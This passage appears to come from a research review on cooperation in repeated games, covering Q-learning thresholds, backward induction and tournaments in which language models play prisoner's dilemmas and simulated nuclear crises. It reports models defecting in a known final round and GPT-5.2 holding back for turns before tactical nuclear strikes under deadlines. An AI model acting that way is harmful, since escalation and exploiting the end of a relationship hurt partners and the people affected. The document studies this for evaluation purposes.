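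In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, nobody can hold a player below 1, since a player who always defects gets at least that much. Steady cooperation at 3 each therefore qualifies, but so do very unequal arrangements. Suppose both players cooperate in about a third of the rounds, and in the rest the first player defects while the second cooperates. The first player then averages about 4.3 and the second 1.01. The second player may accept this if the alternative is mutual defection at 1. No mixture of outcomes gives one player an average of 4.9 and the other 1.01.

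The theorem assumes that players see and remember each other's moves. This version also gives them a shared random signal, such as a public coin toss, to coordinate on. A policy that ignores the past can't punish defection, so agents limited to such policies can sustain only mutual defection. Garrido-Merchán concludes that reporting that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated dilemma is almost uninformative unless the report specifies which equilibrium.

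The theorem also doesn't describe how players would find a cooperative equilibrium. As the gradient calculation showed, independent learners have no reason to cooperate until their partners start to reciprocate, and this is true however patient the learners are.

### Where Q-learners start to cooperate

Schaefer looked for the point where cooperation appears in practice. Pairs of Q-learners that remembered the previous round played million-round games. The simulations covered 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors and learning settings, with 100 games for each. A pair counted as cooperative only if it could recover from mutual defection and neither player was exploited more than half the time.

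All these games met the threshold for the grim strategy, so cooperation was possible in every one. But the learners often defected, and the boundary between cooperation and defection depended partly on how risky cooperation was. The grim threshold doesn't account for this risk because it doesn't include S, the payoff of a lone cooperator.

S matters when a player must choose between the grim strategy and always defecting without knowing which of the two its partner will use. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game with *γ* = 0.8, the grim strategy is the better choice if the partner uses it with a probability above 1/7. If a lone cooperator lost 5 points instead of getting 0, the grim threshold would still be 0.5, but the required probability would rise to 1/2. Schaefer's frontier builds on this calculation by comparing how strongly a population would move towards each strategy once enough of its members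 had adopted it. It also corrects for the learners' random exploration, which usually makes cooperation harder to reach.

Schaefer then compared the learners with people, using data from laboratory experiments with 24 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities. Schaefer matched each human experiment with the 100 simulations closest to it on the two measures that best predicted the learners' behaviour, so the payoffs could differ. The correlation between the cooperation rates of people and Q-learners was consistently above 0.8. This suggests that similar conditions favour cooperation in both groups, although people and Q-learners may come to cooperate in different ways.

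Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied learners that never stop exploring, as pricing software might need to do in a changing market. Such learners don't settle on one strategy for good, so the researchers measured how much of the time they spent cooperating. They compared the stability of win-stay, lose-shift with that of always defecting. A strategy is most fragile in the situation where a learner's estimates for its two actions are closest together, because a small random change can then reverse their order. Win-stay, lose-shift should be the more stable of the two when the discount factor is above

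2(T + P − R − S) / [(1 − *ε*)(2(R − P) − *ε*(R + T − P − S))]

where *ε* is the probability that a learner picks its move at random. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 4 instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged. The grim threshold is then only 0.25, but with *ε* = 0.1 this formula gives 0.85. With the usual reward of 3, it gives at least 1.5. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so defection should dominate in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game however patient the learners are.

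The formula predicted the results of 13,680 simulated settings well, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where perfect prediction scores 1 and always guessing the same outcome scores at most 0.5.

The two studies give different predictions for the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. Under Schaefer's frontier, without the correction for exploration, cooperation would start at a discount factor of about 0.62. Meylahn and Schäfer's prediction is the better guide to this game because their simulations included equivalent payoffs, while Schaefer's covered only games with a slightly higher relative reward for cooperation.

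### When more patience helps, and when it doesn't

Other researchers have placed thousands of Q-learners on a grid, where each plays with its neighbours. More patient learners usually cooperate more there too. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), cooperation was negligible at discount factors of 0.7 or below, however many neighbours each agent had.

In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had groups of five agents decide whether to contribute 1 to a shared pool, which was then multiplied and divided equally. With a discount factor of 0.9, some Q-learning agents began to contribute once the multiplier passed about 3.3, even though a contribution of 1 returned only about 0.66 to the contributor. Agents that copied successful neighbours instead of using Q-learning needed a multiplier of about 4.6. Cooperation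 among the Q-learners failed if they gave little weight to future rewards, or if they learned so fast that new results erased earlier experience.

In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled agents with reputations. An agent's reward gave more weight to its neighbours' payoffs when their reputations were better. Cooperation emerged only with the same combination of slow learning and a high discount factor.

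Some cooperation can survive without much patience. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes two-player simulations in which short-sighted agents still cooperated at a low or moderate level if they learned slowly. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), combining two reputation mechanisms kept cooperation high at every discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9.

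Too much patience can also hurt. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for both their game payoffs and their reputations. Clusters of cooperators were larger at a discount factor of 0.9 than at 0.6, but they stopped growing as the factor approached 1. The researchers attribute this to expectations about the distant future outweighing the immediate benefit of a good reputation. The arithmetic supports their explanation: a steady reward of 1 per round has a discounted total of 10 at *γ* = 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, so an advantage of 0.1 in one round falls from 1% of the total to 0.1%. The estimates also become noisier as *γ* rises, one reason Meylahn and Schäfer tested no values above 0.85.

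In some games, patience gives an agent more reason to defect. In Gathering, the extra apples from removing a rival come only later, so a short-sighted agent has less reason to fire than a patient one. Leibo and colleagues point out that the discount factor makes no difference when apples are very plentiful. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the benefit of defecting comes first and the cost comes later.

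### The discount factor in training and the length of the game

The chance of another round is part of the game, while the designer chooses the discount factor used in training, often picking a lower value because it makes learning more stable. The two have similar effects on what an agent learns, but their values can differ.

Suppose a repeated dilemma continues with probability 0.99 after each round, so it lasts 100 rounds on average. A player who cares only about the total score should cooperate with a partner that uses the grim strategy, because cooperating earns about 300 points and defecting throughout earns about 104. Now suppose an agent is trained for this game with a discount factor of 0.4. In training, cooperation is worth about 5 to the agent and defection about 5.7, so it learns to defect. The agent has learned correctly from its discounted reward, but that reward gives almost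 no weight to anything beyond the next few rounds, so making the game even longer wouldn't help.

If training games also end at random, the effective discount factor is the continuation probability multiplied by the training discount. A continuation probability of 0.9 and a training discount of 0.5 give an effective discount factor of 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5 even though neither number is.

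An agent's time horizon can also be shorter than its training discount suggests, because the discount applies to each step rather than each round. In a game where agents move around a map, 20 steps might pass between a betrayal and the victim's response. With a discount of 0.95 per step, an agent gives that response only 36% of its full weight, compared with 82% for a discount of 0.99. A punishment that would deter an agent trained at 0.99 would therefore hardly deter one trained at 0.95.

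Garrido-Merchán argues that a fair comparison between experiments has to keep the discount factor and the agents' memory the same. If one study reports defection at a discount factor of 0.4 and another reports cooperation at 0.6, the difference may come from the threshold at 0.5, even if the researchers attribute it to their learning algorithms.

### Telling language models how likely another round is

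When a language model plays a game from a prompt, a training discount doesn't apply directly to the game's points. Researchers can instead tell the model how likely the game is to continue and see whether the model plays differently.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did this with the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs. Each tournament began with two copies each of two language models and ten simple programs such as tit-for-tat, for a total of 24 players. In each of five phases, every player played every other player, then strategies that scored well gained copies and weak ones lost them. The prompt gave the models the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after each round. The researchers also stopped any match that reached 30 rounds.

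The table compares each model's cooperation rate with the value of cooperating or defecting against a partner that uses the grim strategy, ignoring the 30-round limit:

| Chance of ending after each round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 63% | 81% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 47% | 80% | 77% | 87% |
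| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | – | – | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the theory predicts, cooperating most of the time when threats could sustain cooperation and almost never when they couldn't. GPT-4o mini cooperated at every setting. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16.

GPT-4o mini's rise to 96% may reflect shorter matches rather than a greater tendency to cooperate. With a 75% chance of ending, matches last 1.3 rounds on average, so most moves are opening moves, made before the partner has had a chance to defect. When a partner did exploit the model and the match continued, the model retaliated in five out of six cases. Schaefer avoided the effect of match length in the human data by comparing only first-round choices.

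The models also explained each move. In a coded sample of about 3,200 explanations, Gemini models referred to the length of the game in about 95% of cases and OpenAI models in about 76%. Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the 75% chance of ending and still cooperated in only one sampled case, where it had wrongly calculated that the match would last four rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the written reasoning shapes the decision. The mistake is consistent with the choice to cooperate, but this is a single case.

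The researchers ran each tournament only once, and the models faced a different mix of opponents as the populations changed. Small differences, such as Gemini's drop from 85% to 77%, could have come from chance or from the change in opponents, but the drop to 2% is too large to explain that way.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which language models cooperated at high rates but hardly responded to the continuation probability, the strongest influence on human cooperation in repeated games. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports a clearer response. Its agents could gossip about one another and choose whether to give up some of their own payoff to help others, with a stated discount factor of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. Most models, especially those designed for reasoning, cooperated more when the discount factor was higher,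 so part of the disagreement may come from differences in how well models reason about the future.

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could send each other messages played the 5, 3, 1, 0 game without being told when it would end, and their average cooperation rate stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. If all players had known that round 15 was the last, the standard prediction would have been defection in every round. When the end is unknown, a player who thinks another round is likely can reasonably keep cooperating.

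## Known endings and backward induction

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation gives players a reason to cooperate. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a player who knows which round is last can defect in it without risk. According to a well-known argument, the same reasoning applies backward through every earlier round, so if everyone knows when play will end, rational players defect from the first round.

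### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Both players know which round is the last.
2. A single round has only one equilibrium, mutual defection.
3. Each player cares only about its own total payoff.
4. Both players are rational, and this stays common knowledge whatever has happened in the game. (Common knowledge means that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.)

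Suppose two players play the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma ten times. No rounds follow round 10, so both defect in it, as they would in a one-round game. Both can foresee this in round 9, and nothing they do then will change it, so they defect in round 9 too and earn 1 or 2 points more than they would by cooperating. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. Each player ends up with 10 points instead of the 30 each would have had if both had cooperated throughout.

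Game theorists call this method backward induction, and the spread of defection from the last round to earlier ones unravelling. The method gives the same answer for ten rounds or a million, but longer games require players to know more about each other. In round 9 of a ten-round game, a player only has to know that its partner is rational. In round 8, it also has to know that its partner knows the same about it, and each earlier round adds another layer of this knowledge.

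The conclusion follows if all four premises hold, so the debate is about the premises.

### When the last round has other equilibria

Agents that also value each other's payoffs may have no reason to defect, even in round 10. If each agent's reward gives the other's payoff a weight *w* above 2/3, cooperating is the best choice in a single round whatever the other does. Backward induction then leads to cooperation in every round.

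At *w* = 0.5, the dilemma becomes a game of chicken, so a single round has two equilibria in which one agent defects and gets 5 while the other cooperates and gets 2.5. If both cooperate, each gets 4.5.

Suppose two such agents play twice. They agree to cooperate in round 1 and then toss a coin to decide who may defect in round 2, so each expects an average of 3.75 from round 2. If one defects in round 1, the other gets to defect in round 2. Breaking the agreement gains 0.5 in round 1 and loses 1.25 in round 2, so both keep it even though they know round 2 is the last.

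Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna proved a general version of this in 1985. If a single round has a better and a worse equilibrium for each of two players, a long enough game with a known end can sustain almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows in an endless game. The disarmament agreement in Welfare Diplomacy also survives a known final year, because the other players can still seize a cheater's territory. A known ending therefore rules out cooperation only in certain games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

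### Doubt about the other player

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that cooperation can survive in the prisoner's dilemma if players are slightly unsure about each other. Suppose a player thinks that its partner might be committed to tit-for-tat, and otherwise expects the partner to defect throughout. The player could also defect throughout. Or it could try cooperation, which means cooperating until the partner defects or the last round arrives, and defecting from then on. Over ten rounds, the two plans earn:

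| Plan | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Defect throughout | 14 | 10 |
| Try cooperation | 32 | 9 |

Trying cooperation risks 1 point for a possible gain of 18, so it is the better plan if the probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat is above 1/19, or about 5%. In a game of 100 rounds, a probability just above 0.5% is enough.

A partner who isn't committed to tit-for-tat then has a reason to play it anyway, because that keeps the other player cooperating. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. In a long game, the players therefore cooperate in nearly every round.

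Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden raised a more basic objection in 1989. According to the backward induction argument, a rational player would never cooperate in round 1 if rationality were common knowledge. If a player does cooperate, the partner has to conclude that one of the argument's premises is false, but the partner needed those premises to predict defection in later rounds. It is hard to see how rationality could stay common knowledge "whatever has happened", since cooperation in round 1 contradicts it. A player who foresees the partner's confusion might cooperate in round 1 on purpose, hoping the partner will cooperate in response.

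Despite this objection, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome. If an equilibrium included some cooperation, there would be a last round in which a player might cooperate. That player could defect in that round and every later one. It would gain immediately and lose nothing afterwards, since its partner was going to defect from then on anyway. This proof doesn't depend on how players interpret surprising moves. Pettit and Sugden dispute the further claim that rational players must end up at the equilibrium.

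Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, asked whether a population would reach the backward-induction outcome without reasoning. In their model, strategies that score well become more common, and occasional mutations keep every strategy present. The first version contained only players who cooperate with cooperators up to some round and then defect. A player who starts defecting one round before everyone else always scores higher, and when mutations are rare, the population has a stable state in which nearly everyone defects from the start.

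The second version added "Convincers", who cooperate in the first two rounds whatever happens, and "Followers", who defect first but respond if their partner cooperates. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a Convincer who meets a Follower earns 0 and then 3, compared with 1 and 1 for two constant defectors. Defection from the first round was still the only equilibrium outcome. But for a large range of payoffs, the population kept cycling between different mixes of strategies. When nobody offers to cooperate, Followers do as well as constant defectors and can spread by chance, and once Followers are common, Convincers do better than constant defectors.

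### Players that can't single out the last round

Backward induction starts with a player who behaves differently in the last round, which takes some memory. A machine can play the grim strategy with two internal states, because it only has to track whether anyone has defected. A machine that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in round 10 has to count the rounds, which takes ten states.

Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that two machines can cooperate in every round in equilibrium if each has at least two states but fewer states than the game has rounds. In a ten-round game, a nine-state machine playing against the grim strategy can first defect in round 9 at the latest. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it would gain 2 points in round 9 and lose 2 in round 10, so its total would not change.

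Roy Radner instead relaxed the assumption of rationality by letting players settle for a nearly optimal plan. Against the grim strategy, cooperating for all ten rounds earns 30 points and the best plan earns 32. The difference is 0.2 points per round, and it falls to 0.02 in a 100-round game. Players who ignore differences this small have no reason to start the unravelling. The same may be true of a learning agent whose estimates are too noisy to show such a difference.

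Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, studies players who can't treat one round differently from another. Each player chooses a probability of following the grim strategy, and that probability has to be the same in every round. Full cooperation over *H* rounds is then an equilibrium exactly when

(*H* − 1)(*R* − *P*) ≥ 2(*T* − *R*)

*T*, *R* and *P* are the usual temptation, reward and punishment payoffs, and *H* is the number of rounds. A player who rarely departs from the grim strategy is about equally likely to do so first in any round. The player gains *T* − *R* once, then loses at least *R* − *P* in each round of punishment that follows. There are (*H* − 1)/2 such rounds on average. Cooperation is stable if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain.

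In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, the condition is 2(*H* − 1) ≥ 4, so full cooperation is an equilibrium when there are three or more rounds. Over three rounds, cooperating throughout earns 9, while defecting with probability one half in each round earns at most 8.25 on average. A player that could choose its round 3 move separately would cooperate twice, then defect, and earn 11, and cooperation could begin to unravel.

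### How people play

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel combined data from earlier experiments with a new one. How much people cooperated at first depended on the payoffs and the number of rounds, neither of which should matter if everyone reasons backwards from the end. But as people played more games, they increasingly cooperated up to a certain round and then defected, and that round slowly moved earlier, in the direction backward induction predicts.

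In a longer study in 2017, Andrew Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games each over 20 weekdays. The typical first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, then stabilised. Roughly 40% of the players were "resilient cooperators", the researchers' term for those who avoided the unravelling even when this significantly reduced their own payoffs. A learning model suggested that a large enough minority of such players could permanently stop the unravelling among people who care only about their payoffs. Kreps and colleagues had described a similar situation, but in this experiment the committed cooperators really existed.

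### How a learning agent works back from the end

A learning agent can arrive at the same result as backward induction without reasoning about anyone's rationality. Suppose two agents play three rounds of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, keep separate estimates for each round, and begin by returning each other's cooperation. The table shows what each move is worth to one agent if its partner cooperates in the current round:

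| Round | What the partner does afterwards | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing, as the game is over | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | Returns cooperation in round 3 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| 2 | Defects in round 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| 1 | Returns cooperation in round 2, defects in round 3 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
| 1 | Defects in rounds 2 and 3 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |

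The estimates for round 3 settle first because they don't depend on later rounds. In round 2, cooperating is better until the partner has also learned to defect in round 3. After that, both agents learn to defect in round 2, and then in round 1.

Backward induction works only if the agents can tell the rounds apart. An agent that sees only the previous pair of moves can recognise round 1, because there is no previous pair. But after mutual cooperation it can't distinguish round 2 from round 3, so it has to treat them alike, like the players in Seven's theorem. An agent that remembers the whole game can count the rounds. If it trains on many ten-round games, it will learn that no reward follows round 10, even if it is never told how long the game lasts.

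Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent "time-aware" if its input includes the remaining time. In one of their examples, a single agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. It can't leave the trap, and it loses 1 for every further step it spends there. A time-aware agent can learn the best plan, which is to jump at the last step, while an agent that can't see the remaining time does best never to jump. Betraying a partner who retaliates likewise brings one immediate gain, then a loss in each remaining round.

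Showing the agent the remaining time also improved results on several simulated robot tasks. A one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance even though it would have fallen over had the episode continued. Designers therefore often have good reasons to show an agent the remaining time, but in a social dilemma this information also lets the agent learn to defect at the end.

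### Time limits that exist only in training

Some tasks have no fixed end, and designers stop each training run after a set time only so that the agent can start again from a new situation. Pardo and colleagues warn against treating such a cut-off as a real ending, and recommend bootstrapping there too. Many learning methods bootstrap, meaning they add the agent's own estimate of future rewards to the reward it has just received.

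Suppose an agent is learning to play an endless prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, against a partner that uses the grim strategy. The discount factor is 0.9, and training stops each game after round 10. If the update treats round 10 as the end of the game, cooperating there is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5, so the agent learns to defect. If the update includes the value of continuing, cooperating is worth 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 and defecting is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.

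In Pardo and colleagues' experiments, which all involved single agents, a hopping robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to keep going for at least a million steps. In a social dilemma, the correction can only be as good as the agent's estimate of the value of continuing the game. If its partner has already learned to defect, that value is low, so including it won't encourage cooperation.

*AI4GCC* (Jiralerspong and Gidel, 2023) concerns a competition in which teams design rules for climate negotiations. The competition tests these rules in a simulation where reinforcement learners play the countries, and each country is tempted to leave climate protection to the others. Jiralerspong and Gidel point out that a fixed number of steps could prevent cooperation through backward induction, and they suggest drawing the number at random.

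They didn't test this in the simulation, and their smaller experiment suggests it wouldn't be enough. They trained agents by self-play on a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end, and the agents still quickly learned to always defect. Piche and colleagues likewise found no difference between games of fixed and random length. A random ending makes cooperative equilibria possible, but agents still have to learn to play them.

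### Language models that know which round is last

Affonso's comparison of 25 language models included ten-round games in which the prompt stated both the total number of rounds and the current round. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated:

| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
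| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6's decline in cooperation had little to do with the ending, since its cooperation hardly changed between rounds 9 and 10. All the models in the table except GPT-5 Nano played only against simple programs, some of which defect often or always. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. A player like this will cooperate less as the game goes on if many of its opponents defect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did react to the last round.

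Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round 9 and in none in round 10. Affonso compares this to the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds a reputation and exploits it at the end. Cooperating until the last round and then defecting is also the best response to a program that plays tit-for-tat, earning 32 points in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Gemini took only the first step of backward induction, since the full argument implies defecting in round 9 as well.

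GPT-5 Nano's behaviour is consistent with full backward induction, but it is also consistent with analysing each round separately and ignoring the future. Affonso favours the second interpretation. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns only 14 points.

The Claude models' last-round cooperation could mean that they value cooperation for its own sake, and their explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. Affonso acknowledges that they may instead just not be inclined to apply backward induction. One test would be to ask a model, before its final move, what its partner can still do to it afterward. If the model answers correctly and cooperates anyway, it hasn't simply overlooked the chance to defect without retaliation.

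The samples for the frontier models are small. With 72 games, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's final-round rate is about 45% to 68%. Even the low end is well above both Gemini 3 Pro's zero and the 10% to 20% that Affonso cites for people.

A bigger problem is that the rates combine ten different games. In one of them, players take units from a shared stock, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. Any division that adds up to exactly 70 is an equilibrium, so backward induction doesn't predict a single outcome. Separate figures for the prisoner's dilemmas would show how much of the last-round cooperation contradicts the theory.

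### Unravelling over many games

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) looked for unravelling in groups of five copies of the same small model. In each episode, every pair played ten rounds of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. The prompt stated the exact number of rounds and included anonymous results from earlier episodes.

People typically cooperate for a while and then switch to defection, so the round of the first defection is a good measure of unravelling. This measure was less useful for the models, because some switched back and forth or defected early for no obvious reason.

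In some groups, two of the five copies had instructions to act as resilient cooperators and not to exploit the final rounds. Their effect on the other three depended on the model. Compared with groups that had no such members, the uninstructed copies of Qwen3-8B cooperated 14 percentage points more often and first defected 1.3 rounds later. The uninstructed copies of Gemma 3 12B cooperated 9 points less often and first defected 2.9 rounds earlier. Committed cooperators may therefore stabilise a group, as they did among people, or give the others someone to exploit.

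Jung and colleagues also tried reminding the models that the best payoff in a single round may not lead to the highest total score. Qwen3-8B often justified defection by calculating the payoffs for one round. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns 4*p* + 1, which is always more. This arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out how the partner will react. With the reminder, Qwen3-8B defected later, while Llama-3.1-8B changed little.

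In separate 30-round games, Qwen3-8B cooperated more with generous opponents than with exploitative ones even without the reminder, which widened the gap from 53 to 80 percentage points. One summary table makes the effect look larger by comparing Qwen's 80 with an average of 29 for three models. The reminder helps with short-sightedness, but a known ending is a different problem because even a perfectly far-sighted player would gain by defecting in the last round.

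### An end effect that wasn't there

The first release of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* described its prisoner's dilemma games as lasting a random number of rounds, from 7 to 15, with the maximum known to the players. It compared the models' cooperation with the prediction of backward induction. The researchers later found that every game had lasted 15 rounds and that the prompts had shown only the current round number, so they withdrew the comparison.

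The researchers also found that a recording error had produced a false sign of unravelling, with cooperation falling to 76% in the original records. A limit on response length had left 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 answers empty, and the software had recorded each empty answer as a defection. Among valid answers from all the models, cooperation was still 89.5% in rounds 11 to 15. The researchers retracted the first release's claim that Kimi K2 showed "strategic defection timing".

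### Hiding or randomising the end

In theory, players would defect in every round of the game that the first release described, despite its random length. In round 15, they know that no further round can follow, so they defect. In round 14, they have a one in two chance of playing again, but they expect to defect if they do, so they defect in round 14 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. A random ending avoids this only if another round is always possible.

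A constant chance of continuing meets this condition. If that chance is 0.9, a player who defects against the grim strategy gains 2 points immediately and loses an expected 18 later. Every experiment has an upper limit on its length, such as a budget or the amount of text a model can process. A very distant limit probably matters little, because players would need an implausibly long chain of backward reasoning to conclude that they should defect from the start.

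Hiding a fixed ending can prevent backward induction by a language model that plays once from a prompt. It is less effective with an agent that trains on the same game thousands of times, because the agent can learn when the game ends by counting the rounds.

Both remedies can fail in deployment, where the end is often visible. A purchasing agent may read that a contract expires on 31 December, or that a newer model will replace it next week. The ending is also part of the scenario in simulated crises with deadlines or a war game of ten periods. If an agent cooperated in training only because its partners could retaliate, a visible ending removes its reason to cooperate. A test with a hidden ending might not reveal this, because Gemini 3 Pro's first nine rounds gave little sign of what it would do in the tenth. Developers who want to know how an agent behaves at the end need to include games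 with a stated last round.

Random endings also don't help sustain cooperation when defection itself ends the relationship. *Seven* analyses a game in which two players share a growing resource that either can sell off at any time. A player who sells alone gets five times as much as the other and ends the game, so the other can't retaliate. Under certain conditions on how the resource grows, both players sell immediately in every equilibrium, even if the game has no last round.

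Another remedy is to let future partners see what an agent did in its last round with its current partner. Jung and colleagues tested a version of this in one-round games. They told the model in about half the games that future opponents would see its choice, and in the rest that its choice would stay private. Telling models that their choices would be public raised cooperation by about 12 percentage points for reasoning models and 4 for the others. The incentive lasts only while the agent expects to meet new partners, so the original problem returns in a game it knows is its last.

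## Objectives and deadlines in simulated crises

A known ending matters in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because nobody can retaliate after the last round. In a crisis between states, one side is usually winning and the other losing, so an ending can also make a defeat permanent.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat faced fictional international crises. All five models escalated to some degree. They seemed to understand escalation but not de-escalation, and one of the researchers, Jacquelyn Schneider, said, "We don't really know why that is" (quoted in OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). Those models are now obsolete, but researchers still disagree about the cause.

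### A nuclear crisis with and without a deadline

Payne's nuclear crisis simulation, published in February 2026, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, six between each pair of models and one between each model and a copy of itself.

Every turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then chooses a public signal of its intentions and an action from the 30-step ladder. The action need not match the signal. The side that acts at the higher level gains territory, and a lead of 5 points wins the game outright. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end wins.

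Nine of the 21 games had no deadline in the scenario, and the other twelve had one after 12 to 20 turns. The table excludes self-play games from the wins but includes them in the average action level. On the action scale, 80 is a full-scale conventional assault and 450 is a tactical nuclear strike.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without | Average action with |
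|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final nuclear warning). Claude's results got worse mainly because GPT-5.2 had changed its play and beat Claude in all three of their deadline games.

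The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is better established than the change in its win rate. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight deadline games. If deadlines made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time. GPT-5.2 took an action scored at 450 or higher in one of the four open-ended games and all eight deadline games, a gap that would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

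GPT-5.2's earlier restraint also misled its opponents. In one 20-turn game against Gemini, it held back for 18 turns and then chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, but on that turn GPT-5.2 publicly signaled the same level of attack that it chose. The signal didn't help Gemini, because players see each other's signals only after both have moved.

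### What else changed with the deadline

Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. The open-ended games were about wavering allies and rising powers, while the deadline games used four other scenarios. In one, a nuclear attack is imminent and success requires "decisive nuclear action". In another, there is a plot to overthrow the government and "all options must be considered". Prompts like these could increase escalation even without a deadline, as the added sentences about state survival did for some models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

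The mining concession scenario is a fairer test because its text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 won both of its games there, with peaks between 450 and 725. It never went above 450 in an open-ended game. But this scenario also has a winner-takes-all rule that the open-ended scenarios lack, so the deadline still isn't the only difference.

The open-ended games also had a limit of 40 turns, and the models knew this. Backward induction applies to an ending 40 turns away much as it does to one 15 turns away, so it can't explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently in the two kinds of game. The difference might come from the closeness of the deadline, the rule for deciding the winner or the wording of the scenarios.

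Payne argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios for the deadline to be the likely cause. Claude's and Gemini's behaviour gives this some support, because wording that pushes players towards nuclear weapons should have affected them too. But both already escalated freely without a deadline, so they may have had little restraint for the wording to reduce.

A direct comparison would run the same scenario with and without the deadline. Payne mentions early games in which GPT-5.2 stayed restrained despite the warning of an imminent attack because no deadline was enforced. But the paper gives no figures for these games and doesn't list the scenario among the open-ended ones.

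### Nuclear use, accidents and concessions

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. This figure appears to count every action scored at 450 or higher, including threats to destroy cities (850) and final warnings (950). In its notes, Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". The share of games in which a player used a nuclear weapon may therefore be lower.

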